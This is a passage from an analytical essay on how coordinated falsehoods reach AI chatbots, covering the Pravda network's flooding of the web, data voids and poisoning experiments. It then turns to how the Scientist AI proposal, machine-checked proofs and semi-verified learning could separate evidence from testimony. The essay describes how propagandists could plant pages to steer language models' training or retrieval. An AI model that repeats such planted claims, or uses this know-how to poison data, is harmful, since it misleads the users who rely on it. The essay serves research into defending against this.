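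This explains well which questions produced Pravda links, but it does not rule out manipulation. Nobody else writes about an event that never happened, so an invented story is in a data void until someone refutes it. One NewsGuard question was whether President Zelensky spent Western military aid on a mountain retreat that Hitler had used. Newspapers had no reason to report that he hadn't until the story spread.

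Alyukov and colleagues reply that a campaign exploiting data voids would concentrate on obscure subjects, while the Pravda sites translate pro-Kremlin content indiscriminately. But a network that publishes 10,000 articles a day will fill many data voids without targeting them. A campaign that did influence training would also have its largest effect on subjects with few other pages, so finding Pravda links mainly on those subjects does little to distinguish between the two explanations.

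The data void account also explains the Pravda links better than it explains the false answers. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, but it never cited a Pravda site. Copilot gave 28 of the 34 answers with Pravda links, and most of the 34 either warned that the claim was unverified or connected it to disinformation. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim. Alyukov and colleagues' data can't show where most of the other false answers came from.

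Links can also hide where a claim began. In Maristany de las Casas's audit, ChatGPT cited, alongside reliable sources, an Azerbaijani website's repost of an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports that Wikipedia articles cited Pravda sites. Wikipedia is a popular source of training text, so a claim from a Pravda site could reach a model through Wikipedia even if the model's developer had excluded every Pravda site.

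Maristany de las Casas recommends that companies block sources linked to the Russian state or label them clearly. This would help with known outlets, but organisers can set up new ones. NewsGuard (2025) found that covert Russian operations had overtaken official state media as the largest source of false claims about the war in Ukraine that year. By July 2026, *Russia-Ukraine Disinformation Tracking Center* (Roache, Tewa and colleagues) listed 561 websites that spread such claims.

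### What audits cannot show about training

Some news coverage, including the headline of Meduza's article, described the Pravda network as having entered the chatbots' training data. But Sadeghi and Blachez wrote that the network was infiltrating "retrieved data", meaning what chatbots find when they search. An audit of a chatbot with web access cannot reliably distinguish the effects of training from those of retrieval. A link shows that the system retrieved a page, but not whether the model would have given the same answer without it. A false answer with no link might come from training, from a page the chatbot read but did not cite, or from the model's invention.

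Maristany de las Casas says that limited access to data makes it impossible to assess whether such grooming is happening on a large scale. Outside researchers could learn more by asking the same questions with web search switched off. If a model still asserted a claim that only the network had published, retrieval could not be the reason, although the researchers would need to check that the model had not guessed yes. Developers could search their training text for the network's articles, or train two otherwise identical models, one with the articles and one without. The poisoning experiments used this second method to show that planted documents caused the change, but their models were much smaller than the ones behind leading chatbots.

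Like TruthfulQA, the NewsGuard audit used only claims already identified as false, so it cannot measure how often chatbots repeat coordinated falsehoods that nobody has exposed.

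## What evidence is not testimony, and how could a world model keep it apart from claims?

Anyone who audits chatbots for propaganda needs to know which claims are false, and finding that out eventually takes evidence that the people spreading them do not control. Each kind of non-testimonial evidence rules out some shared errors but not others:

| Evidence | What it shows directly | Shared errors it rules out | Shared errors that can remain |
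|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | A formal statement follows from the axioms | A faulty argument that experts find convincing | A formal statement that doesn't mean what people think |
| Computation | A program gave this output for this input | Slips in working out the answer | Bugs, bad data, wrong assumptions |
| Sensor record | An instrument gave this reading | Beliefs and motives of the people nearby | Faulty calibration, wrong labels |
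| Experiment | This happened when researchers did that | Whatever the researchers randomised or controlled | A flawed protocol, selective or false reports |
| Resolved prediction | An earlier forecast matched the outcome | Explanations that fit the outcome only afterwards | Luck, hidden failures, disputed outcomes |

Evidence by itself always shows less than people want to know. Inferring the rest takes further assumptions, and many people can share a wrong assumption.

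### Machine-checked proofs

Mathematicians usually establish a theorem by persuading other mathematicians, who may all miss the same gap in an argument. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, an author writes both the theorem and its proof, and a program accepts the proof only if each step follows from the axioms or earlier steps by a fixed rule. The author's reputation and the number of experts who believe the result make no difference.

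The program cannot check whether the theorem is the one the author meant to prove. Suppose someone wants to prove something about all prime numbers but mistakenly writes the theorem for even primes greater than 2. No such primes exist, so any claim about them is true, and the program will accept the proof. Somebody has to compare the formal statement with the intended one, and people who misunderstand the problem in the same way will all approve the wrong statement.

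A recent example shows the value and limits of this check. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, most of them produced by an unreleased model, claiming progress on 372 problems. About 42% of the main results came with Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), and OpenAI acknowledged that some of the others might contain errors. It withdrew three manuscripts within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

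A single mistake led OpenAI to withdraw three mathematics papers. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) explains that a wrong sign invalidated a central argument and a construction that two derivative papers relied on. OpenAI revised another fourteen manuscripts. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard looked at thirty manuscripts in his own field and found only one with a formal check.

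The number of manuscripts is a poor guide to how much evidence they contain, because one model wrote most of them by the same procedure and several may support a single result. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had posed the model roughly 4,000 problems. If the model had produced a convincing but wrong proof for 2% of those, about 80 of the 372 results would be false. The 2% is only an illustration, and the mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be right or fixable. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which would help readers judge the unchecked proofs. Failed attempts at other problems have no bearing on whether a sound machine-checked proof is valid.

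Another model's opinion of a result does not replace checking it. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes asking GPT-5.6 Sol about the release, and the model called at least one of the high-profile results "a serious hallucination". This is testimony from a model that OpenAI also trained, and such testimony may reject a correct result or accept a false one.

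Even a Lean proof can leave a reader relying on someone's word. In September, OpenAI released a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge later found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the machine check supports the result but not the argument in the paper.

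Formalising a result also doesn't help much if the proof and the formal statement rest on the same misunderstanding. For the earlier release described in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the model that found the arguments also translated them into Lean. If it had misread a problem, it could have put the same misreading into both versions.

An announcement that a proof exists is weaker still. In late October OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework central to modern physics, rests on sound mathematics. OpenAI kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. Until the committee releases it, everyone else has only testimony.

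### Computations and sensor records

Anyone with the program and the data can repeat a computation and expose a false report of its output, but repeating it doesn't expose a bug. In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely discovered that Intel's Pentium processor got certain divisions wrong. A million people could have checked one of those divisions on Pentiums and agreed on the same wrong number, but a computer with a different processor gave the right one.

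A correct computation is also only as accurate as its inputs. Careful arithmetic could not make up for Millikan's wrong value for the viscosity of air.

Sensors are useful because their readings don't depend on what anybody hopes to see. But if a factory calibrates all its thermometers against one that reads half a degree too high, they will all share that error. The temperatures they give will be wrong, but they can still show correctly that today is two degrees warmer than yesterday, because the error cancels when we subtract one reading from the other.

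A record also needs a label stating where it came from, and the label is often testimony. Anyone with access could measure the Piltdown bones, but their supposed origin rested on Dawson's word.

### Experiments and predictions

An experiment can remove a bias that observational studies share, as random assignment did for hormone therapy. But very few people witness an experiment, so almost everyone has only a report of it, as does any AI system that learns from text.

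Suppose that an experiment would give a positive result 90% of the time if a claim is true and 0.9% of the time if it is false. For the people in the laboratory, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 100. Now suppose that there is a 2% chance the researchers would have reported a positive result whatever happened. For a reader, the ratio is:

(0.02 + 0.98 × 0.9) / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.009) ≈ 31

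A fairly small doubt about the reporting has removed more than two thirds of the weight of the evidence for the reader. Other laboratories reduce that doubt if they repeat the experiment, provided they also publish their failures. The reader still learns of each replication through a report, but several unconnected reports are much less likely to all be false than a single report is.

Predictions have an advantage over explanations because a forecaster cannot adjust a dated forecast after seeing what happened. However, forecasters can still hide their failures. A swindler could write to 1,024 investors, telling half that a share price will rise this week and the other half that it will fall. Each week after that, he could write only to those who had received the right forecast, splitting them in half again. After ten weeks, one investor would have received ten correct predictions in a row,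 which would be worthless as evidence.

A theory can also predict well without being true. Ptolemy's astronomy placed the Earth at the centre of the universe and still forecast the positions of the planets well enough to be useful for centuries. Some forecasts bring about their own success, and Bengio and colleagues give the example of election predictions that influence the election. Someone also has to decide whether a forecast came true, which is easy for an eclipse but hard for a claim that a government will become less stable.

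### The Scientist AI pipeline

An ordinary language model receives a sensor log, a theorem and a rumour in the same form, as text to predict. The Scientist AI is a proposal for keeping them apart. In the 2025 version, a world model generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine uses them to answer questions. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* gives a more detailed design, which works roughly as follows:

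1. **Turn every source into statements that are either true or false.** "Hello!" is neither, but "Yoshua Bengio said 'Hello!'" is a statement that can be true.
2. **Separate observations from claims.** Direct measurements, outputs of executed computations and proven statements count as observations, written in "factual syntax", which is a plain statement about the world. Almost everything else becomes a communication act, with its source, venue and date. If the Flat Earth Society's website states that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards, the system records only that the Society stated this.
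3. **Look for explanations.** Whenever someone asserts x, the system must consider the latent variable "x is true" as a possible explanation. A component called the Explainer can suggest others, such as the author's motives. These hypotheses are also in factual syntax, but the system has to estimate how probable they are.
4. **Train a Predictor.** It starts from a prior, a set of initial probabilities that gives more weight to simpler accounts of the world. Training moves its answers towards the probabilities that follow from updating this prior on all the recorded data.
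5. **Answer questions.** A user who asks whether x is true should get the probability of x, which may be very different from the probability that somebody would say x. The Predictor can answer immediately or average over several sets of explanations from the Explainer.
6. **Decide whether to release the answer.** A guardrail withholds it if releasing it would raise the odds of a specified harm by too much.

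Under these rules, the system records a scientific consensus as a large number of communication acts. It can treat the accepted theory as a hypothesis and compare it with its rivals. If such a system had read the biology of the 1940s, it would have correctly recorded that many people asserted that humans have 48 chromosomes, although the actual number is 46.

OpenAI's manuscripts would contain both proven statements and claims. A theorem with a Lean proof would count as proven, exactly as it is written in Lean. The abstract's English description of that theorem would be a claim by its author, as would every result without a machine check.

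The design is still theoretical. It relies on several premises that nobody has tested in a working system, and its designers say so.

### Three sources and one measurement

To see what the latent variables do, suppose a system gives x a 50% probability, and then three news sites assert it. A site that works alone asserts x with probability 70% if x is true and 30% if it is false. If the system considers no explanation that connects the sites, it multiplies their likelihood ratios to get (7/3)³, or about 12.7, which raises the probability of x to 93%.

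Now suppose that the system also considers a latent common cause. It gives a 10% probability to an organiser who controls all three sites and has them assert x whether or not it is true. The probabilities of the three assertions are then:

- If x is true: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.7³ ≈ 0.409
- If x is false: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3³ ≈ 0.124

The likelihood ratio falls to about 3.3, and the probability of x falls to 77%. An instrument that is right 95% of the time, whichever answer is correct, then measures whether x is true. A positive result multiplies the odds of x by 19, and a negative result divides them by 19.

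| What the system considers | Probability of x after three assertions | After a measurement against x | After a measurement for x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three independent sites | 93% | 40% | 99.6% |
| A possible organiser | 77% | 15% | 98% |

The measurement is also evidence about the sites. The probability that one organiser controls them rises from 10% to 38% when they agree, then to 72% when the measurement contradicts them. The system should therefore trust them less on other subjects too, including some that nobody has measured.

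After the negative measurement in this example, there is an 85% chance that a fourth site, which the organiser would also control, will assert x, but only a 15% chance that x is true. A language model learns to estimate the chance that a site will assert x, but its users usually want the chance that x is true.

All of these figures depend on how the system records the measurement. Recording "the instrument gave a negative result" leaves x with a probability of 15%, but recording "x is false" as an observation sets that probability to zero, and no later evidence can raise it. The design assumes that every recorded observation is true, so the system could store thousands of readings from a faulty reference thermometer as established facts about the weather.

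Designers could avoid this by treating instruments as the proposal treats authors. They would record what the thermometer displayed and use latent variables for the actual temperature and a calibration fault. The proposal allows this but doesn't require it, because its definition of an observation includes any "directly measured value".

### Where a shared error could still get through

The designers have listed requirements for the step that separates claims from observations, but they have not written an algorithm for it. One of their examples shows how difficult the boundary is to draw. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* treats "The Earth orbits the Sun" as a verified fact. The statement is true, but astronomers concluded it from many observations, not from a single measurement, a computation or a proof. A designer who applied the same standard in 1940 might have recorded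 "Humans have 48 chromosomes" as verified, because that count was widely accepted then, though it was wrong.

Medical data raise a similar difficulty. The designers expect the training data to include observations from medical studies, but developers usually get these from published papers. If a paper's figures count as observations, the system cannot allow for the possibility that the researchers made them up. If they count as communication acts, most experiments are testimony, and the system has much less direct evidence than it first appears.

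The designers reply that sorting errors should be rare. When the system is unsure about a record, it can give less confident answers or none, and data-quality checks can flag suspicious records. This is reasonable for scattered errors. But if the people who write the sorting rules share a misconception, records that express it will look normal to them, and the checks will probably miss them.

The designers also assume that "factual" explanations will dominate. With enough data, they expect the best explanations of what people write to include variables about the world as well as variables about what other people have written. They argue that the state of the world usually causes people's beliefs. One fact about a chemical compound can also explain what many authors say about it in different places, whereas an account based only on their statements has to explain each separately. Facts also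 constrain one another, while people can make statements that contradict each other.

These are good reasons to expect variables about the world to be useful, but they don't show that the system will give those variables the right values. In 1940, the statement about the world "Humans have 48 chromosomes" explained what hundreds of textbooks said, but so did "The textbooks copied Painter." Even if the assumption about factual explanations holds, the system could settle on the wrong explanation.

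A related worry is that the system might attach a wrong meaning to a factual statement. The designers argue that such a mistake would usually conflict with measurements, logical consequences or what other sources report. The same argument works against a false belief, but only where something in the data conflicts with it. Krestnikov's small models showed no general preference for the truth over a single consistent false rule. Those models learned by predicting text, so a Scientist AI might do better, and the designers describe their assumption as something to test. They suggest checking whether the system gives consistent answers when a question is reworded or translated, and whether it distinguishes "x is true" from "someone said x".

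Deliberate deception is another problem because the accuracy argument requires that nobody has selected the data to steer the system. The designers think this would be difficult and very unlikely to happen by accident, but they leave such attacks out of their analysis. Propagandists can attempt something similar by flooding the web before a developer collects its pages.

The designers expect the system to resist planted falsehoods to some extent, because it treats a planted page as evidence only that somebody wrote it, and must weigh the page's claim against other explanations. In the example of the three news sites, this lowered the likelihood ratio from 12.7 to 3.3, but only because the system considered the possibility that an organiser was behind them. The proposal requires the Explainer to suggest "x is true" for every assertion of x, but not to suggest that the sources might have a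 common cause.

Information about sources can help the Explainer, but an organiser can falsify that too. If an organiser names 150 sites after different towns, their records will appear to come from 150 publishers. The designers acknowledge that attacks on the sorting step, or on the training data as a whole, might still succeed.

Their definition of success would not reveal such a failure. They call a Predictor accurate if it understands the questions and its answers approach the probabilities that follow from its prior and its data. If all the relevant records share an error and no measurement contradicts it, those probabilities will favour the error, and a Predictor that reproduced them would count as accurate. It would also be honest by their definition, because it would report its probabilities without trying to influence anybody.

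The designers acknowledge that the target probabilities can be wrong when the data are insufficient or the prior is bad, and say the system should express its uncertainty or decline to answer when the evidence is thin. But whether the system treats the evidence as thin depends on its prior. Given the same three assertions and no measurement, the system that allowed for an organiser gave x a probability of 77%, and the one that didn't gave it 93%.

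## How much non-testimonial evidence is enough?

A few good experiments can overturn a consensus if the reasoner has not given it too much weight. When thousands of claims are in doubt, nobody can run an experiment on each, but a few checks may still reveal which sources to believe. The number of checks needed depends much more on how the sources go wrong than on how much testimony there is.

### One claim

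Suppose a claim starts at even odds and every source then supports it. If there is a 5% chance that the consensus does not depend on the truth, as in the earlier example, this agreement raises the odds to at most 39 to 1.

An experiment that is right 90% of the time is nine times as likely to contradict a false claim as a true one. One contrary result therefore cuts odds of 39 to 1 in favor of a claim to about 4 to 1. A second, independent contrary result makes the odds about 2 to 1 against the claim, and a third makes them about 19 to 1 against.

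Now suppose that the reasoner treats 1,000 agreeing documents as independent witnesses, each right 60% of the time. Each document multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, so together they multiply them by 1.5^1000, a number with 177 digits. Each contrary experiment still divides the odds by only 9. To get back to even odds, the reasoner needs:

number of experiments = 1,000 × ln(1.5) / ln(9) ≈ 184.5

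It would take 185 contrary experiments to convince this reasoner that the claim is probably false. The table gives the number needed for experiments of different quality:

| How often each experiment is right | Consensus worth 39 to 1 | 100 documents, counted as independent | 1,000 documents, counted as independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 101 | 1,001 |
| 70% | 5 | 48 | 479 |
| 90% | 2 | 19 | 185 |
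| 99% | 1 | 9 | 89 |

If the reasoner allows for a shared error, the number of experiments needed to refute a false claim stays small however many documents agree. Otherwise, it grows in proportion to the number of documents, so anyone can make a claim harder to refute by publishing more of them.

These figures also assume that the experiments fail independently. Suppose a flaw common to all of them has a 1% chance of producing a contrary result whether or not the claim is true. Two contrary results then have a likelihood ratio of about 41 instead of 81, which barely offsets the consensus. The ratio peaks at about 67 after three contrary results, so repeating the same experiment cannot move the odds past about 1.7 to 1 against the claim. Adding three contrary results from a different kind of experiment, with a separate 1% chance of a common flaw, would move the odds to about 110 to 1 against.

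### Many claims

One check can help with many claims if it shows which sources are reliable. In what Charikar and colleagues call semi-verified learning, an inquirer has a few data points she knows are genuine and a large dataset of which an unknown part is genuine and the rest could be anything. The large dataset cannot help her unless she assumes something about it. If a fraction α of it is genuine, list-decodable learning can reduce the possibilities to a short list of m candidates, and about log(m) verified points are enough to choose among them. Going from ten candidates to a million multiplies the number of verified points needed by only about six.

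Each verified point replaces a great deal of guessing. Suppose three would be enough to find the answer, but the inquirer has none. She could draw groups of three points from the untrusted data and work out an answer from each. If a tenth of the data is genuine, only about one group in a thousand will be entirely genuine, so she would end up with a list of about a thousand answers.

To see where the logarithm comes from, suppose each candidate is a complete answer sheet and exactly one is entirely right. The inquirer checks random questions by a method that never errs, and discards any candidate that gets one wrong. Suppose also that every wrong candidate answers at least a fraction d of the questions incorrectly.

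1. A wrong candidate passes one check with probability at most 1 − d, and t checks with probability at most (1 − d)^t.
2. There are fewer than m wrong candidates, so the probability that any of them survives is less than m(1 − d)^t.
3. If she tolerates a probability of error e, she sets m(1 − d)^t equal to e and solves for t:

number of checks = ln(m/e) / −ln(1 − d)

With e at 1%, this gives:

| Share of questions a wrong candidate fails (d) | 10 candidates | 1,000 candidates | 1 million candidates |
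|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 17 | 27 |
| 5% | 135 | 225 | 360 |
| 1% | 688 | 1,146 | 1,833 |
| 0.1% | 6,905 | 11,508 | 18,412 |
| 0 | No number is enough | No number is enough | No number is enough |

The number of checks needed depends little on the number of candidates, but it is very large when falsehoods are rare. If an organiser's outlets lie on ten questions out of 10,000, d is 0.1%. Even if the inquirer never checks the same question twice, she needs to check about half of the 10,000 to be 99% sure of choosing the right candidate out of ten.

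She can do much better by choosing what to check. Any two candidates disagree on at least one question, and checking that question eliminates at least one of them. Nine such checks therefore always reduce ten candidates to at most one, however rarely they disagree. If all ten fail, the right answer was not on the list, perhaps because the honest sources share an error.

Choosing which questions to check doesn't help if nobody can check the ones that matter. Suppose a news agency reports accurately on everything outsiders can verify but lies about what two presidents said to each other in private. Every available check is consistent with both "the agency is always accurate" and "the agency is accurate except about private conversations", so d is zero and the checks can't expose the lie. The inquirer can only assume that the agency is equally reliable about private conversations, which is what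 a skilled propagandist would want. Sometimes a new method makes a question checkable, as the fluorine test did for the Piltdown bones.

### Crowds that are mostly unreliable

Steinhardt and colleagues worked out how many items a manager must rate herself when most of the people rating them for her may be colluding. Suppose that she wants to select the best fraction β of the items, that a fraction α of the raters are reliable, and that her selection may be worse than the ideal one by ε on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Ignoring constants, it is enough for her to rate this many:

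manager's ratings = log(1/(αβε)) / (βε²)

The number of ratings she must make does not depend on how many raters or items there are, but halving ε roughly quadruples it. Steinhardt and colleagues show that she could not manage with many fewer, because her task is at least as hard as telling slightly biased coins apart by tossing them.

The number of items each crowd member must rate is proportional to 1/(βα³ε⁴), where α is the reliable share of the crowd. If α falls from a half to a tenth, each member must rate 125 times as many items, while the manager's own work hardly changes.

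The guarantee still requires reliable raters who make independent errors and rank items roughly as the manager would, though some can be harsher than others. It also assumes her own ratings are right on average. She rates items after the crowd has finished, so colluders cannot adjust their ratings to hers.

The theorem defines an item's true quality as the manager's average rating of it. If she shares a misconception with some of the raters, her own checks won't correct it, because the method will favour those raters and return the misconception as the truth.

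In *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd*, Zeng and Shen (2023) let the inquirer occasionally consult an expert who is always right. Suppose that a fifth of a large crowd is honest, and that every honest worker has at least a 99% chance of being right about any item. At least 19.8% of the crowd will then give the right answer, so the inquirer can accept any answer that gets more than 80.2% of the votes. She can consult the expert about only some of the closer votes and discard the workers who got those wrong. She can catch many of the colluders if they lie, and the majority is right if they don't. The number of consultations does not grow with the amount of data she collects.

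Zeng and Shen mention that more than 60% of people wrongly believe Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Their method could refer this question to the expert, because 60% is below the threshold. But if 85% of the workers held the misconception, the inquirer would accept the wrong answer without consulting the expert. This would violate the assumption that a fifth of the crowd is nearly always right about every item, but she would have no sign of that.

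In theory, an inquirer can recover the truth even when far fewer than a fifth of the sources are honest. Meister and Valiant (2017), in *A Data Prism*, consider evaluators who each answer ten randomly chosen yes-or-no questions. Ten questions have 1,024 possible sets of answers. If more than one evaluator in 1,024 is honest and makes no mistakes, the right set will make up more than 1/1,024 of the responses to those ten questions, so the inquirer can rule out any rarer set. Doing this for every group of ten questions leaves a limited number of clusters of similar answer sheets. She can then pick a nearly correct sheet by verifying a number of answers that doesn't depend on how many questions there are.

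If only one evaluator in 1,024 is honest, the others can make every set of answers equally common, so the responses contain no information. If honest evaluators are wrong 10% of the time, the share that must be honest rises to more than about one in 357. The method is impractical because it needs at least on the order of n^10 evaluators for n questions, or 10^30 for a thousand questions.

Meister and Valiant also explain why they can promise only a nearly correct sheet. The responses might show that at most nine questions have the answer "no" but not which ones. Finding them requires a number of verified answers proportional to the total number of questions, as the formula for d implies.

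For quantities, untrusted data are worth using only when there are many to estimate. Chen and colleagues show that about log(L)/ε² trusted points can select the best of L candidates to within ε standard deviations. If a tenth of the data is genuine and ε is 0.1, this is roughly 53,000 points, ignoring constants. Averaging trusted points alone would take about 100 per quantity, so using untrusted data would reduce the number of trusted points needed only with more than about 530 quantities.

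### Correcting a large biased dataset

Large datasets often contain the same bias throughout even though nobody lied, as in the observational studies of hormone therapy. In *Removing Hidden Confounding by Experimental Grounding*, Kallus, Puli and Shalit (2018) use a small randomised trial to correct such a dataset, even for people unlike those in the trial.

Suppose hospital records suggest that a drug lowers blood pressure by 10 points at age 50, 14 at 60 and 12 at 70. Patients who take it also look after their health better, so some of the reduction may not be due to the drug. A trial of people aged 50 to 60 finds reductions of 8 points at 50 and 10 at 60, so the records overstate the benefit by 2 points and 4 points. If the overstatement grows steadily with age, it will be 6 points at 70, and the corrected estimate at that age is 6 points.

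The correction assumes that the bias follows a simple pattern, such as a straight line, which the trial can measure. This is a weaker assumption than the usual one of no hidden bias, because a bias of zero is also a straight line. But if the overstatement stopped growing at 60, the right answer for 70-year-olds would be 8 points, and neither dataset would reveal the mistake. The method also assumes that taking part in the trial doesn't change how people respond to the drug.

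Kallus and colleagues tested this using the test scores of 4,218 pupils in a Tennessee experiment that randomly assigned pupils to small or regular classes. To create a biased dataset, they removed the higher-scoring half of the small-class pupils, which made small classes look less useful than they were. They then corrected it with an unbiased sample of 10% to 50% of the rural and inner-city pupils. The corrected estimates were consistently more accurate than estimates from either dataset alone. But the researchers created the bias themselves, and real hidden biases may follow more complicated patterns.

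Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, deal with a similar problem, in which a machine-learning system makes a very large number of cheap predictions and researchers can check only a few. Their estimate of an average is:

corrected average = average prediction for the unchecked cases − average error of the predictions in the checked cases

Suppose a system examines satellite images of a million plots of land and classes 30% of them as deforested. Inspectors visit another 100 random plots and find that 20 are deforested, but the system had classed 28 of the 100 as deforested. It overstated deforestation by 8 percentage points in this sample, so the corrected estimate is 22%.

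If the system was wrong about ten of the 100 plots, reporting deforestation that wasn't there on nine and missing it on one, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 3.1 points. The inspectors' results alone would have a standard error of 4 points, and inspectors working without the system would need about 170 visits to match the corrected estimate. Another million images would hardly help, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty is about the system's errors, which only visits can measure.

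Angelopoulos and colleagues tried their method on seven real problems. In every one, treating the predictions as if they were measurements gave a confidence interval that missed the true value. For six of the problems, the table gives the number of checked cases needed to establish a result, such as that some of the Amazon had been deforested:

| Problem | With corrected predictions | With checked cases alone | Saving |
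|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structure | 316 | 799 | 60% |
| Shapes of galaxies | 189 | 449 | 58% |
| Deforestation | 21 | 35 | 40% |
| Income | 177 | 282 | 37% |
| Health insurance | 5,569 | 6,653 | 16% |
| Gene expression | 764 | 900 | 15% |

The original method can do worse than using the checked cases alone if the predictions are poor. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by giving the predictions less weight when they are less informative. With the best weight and plenty of unchecked cases, it reduces the number of checks needed by a fraction about equal to the square of the correlation between predictions and truth. A correlation of 0.5 reduces it by 25%, and one of 0.9 by 81%. A negative correlation also helps, because a source that is reliably wrong is useful once the checks have shown that it is.

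Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, tested the approach on six collections of machine translations, estimating how much better human raters judged one translation system to be than another. With only a language model's scores, their 95% intervals contained the true difference about 30% of the time. After correction with a small number of human scores, the intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than intervals from the human scores alone. With few human scores, the standard test was less reliable, and in simulations its false-positive rate exceeded the intended 5%.

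The "truth" in that study was what human raters thought, and the checked galaxies were images that volunteers had classified by eye. Correction moves the predictions towards whatever the checkers report, so it would preserve any mistake the checkers share. The checkers must also choose their cases at random. If inspectors visited just the plots near roads, they would measure the system's errors only near roads.

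Applied to testimony, the method could use a few hundred checks to estimate what share of a million claims is false, but it would not identify which ones.

### When only beliefs remain

All these methods need at least some checks. Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives*, modelled what happens as physical evidence disappears and only beliefs are left. In their simulated mining settlement, saboteurs cut the supports of a mine at night, unseen, and the mine face collapses days later. A tribunal follows fixed rules to decide who was responsible, using tool marks on the supports and the inhabitants' stored beliefs about matters such as who had neglected maintenance.

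Marsden and colleagues varied how many of the tool marks the examiners could read, and ran each case with and without access to the inhabitants' beliefs. Each cell gives the result of 102 verdicts on faces that saboteurs had really damaged:

| Readable tool marks | With beliefs: correct / unexplained / innocent person blamed | Without beliefs: correct / unexplained / innocent person blamed |
|---|---|---|
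| All | 70 / 28 / 4 | 75 / 27 / 0 |
| Half | 35 / 37 / 30 | 39 / 63 / 0 |
| None | 0 / 42 / 60 | 0 / 102 / 0 |

When only beliefs remained, the tribunal never identified the sabotage and blamed an innocent person in 60 of 102 cases. Without the beliefs, it left every case unexplained. Beliefs did some harm even when all the marks were readable, partly because examiners did not look closely at a face they already expected to fail.

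Testimony became useful once somebody had seen the crime. In a follow-up with 107 verdicts, Marsden and colleagues gave one eligible miner, if any was available, a true first-hand memory of each cut. When no marks were readable, the tribunal correctly named 16 saboteurs and blamed 55 innocent people, down from 65. The witnesses never led the tribunal to name the wrong person, but they were truthful by design, and the tribunal could not check that.

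The simulation shows how a lack of physical evidence can lead to false accusations, but its figures come from one invented world. A tribunal with stricter rules for using beliefs might have left more cases unexplained and blamed fewer people. The beliefs in this experiment were also not a coordinated falsehood.

In another experiment, Marsden and colleagues gave some of the simulated inhabitants false testimony from a source they trusted. Each week-long run with trusting inhabitants produced about 900 futile actions. The simulation blocked every one, but the inhabitants kept trying because their decision rules did not take failed attempts into account.
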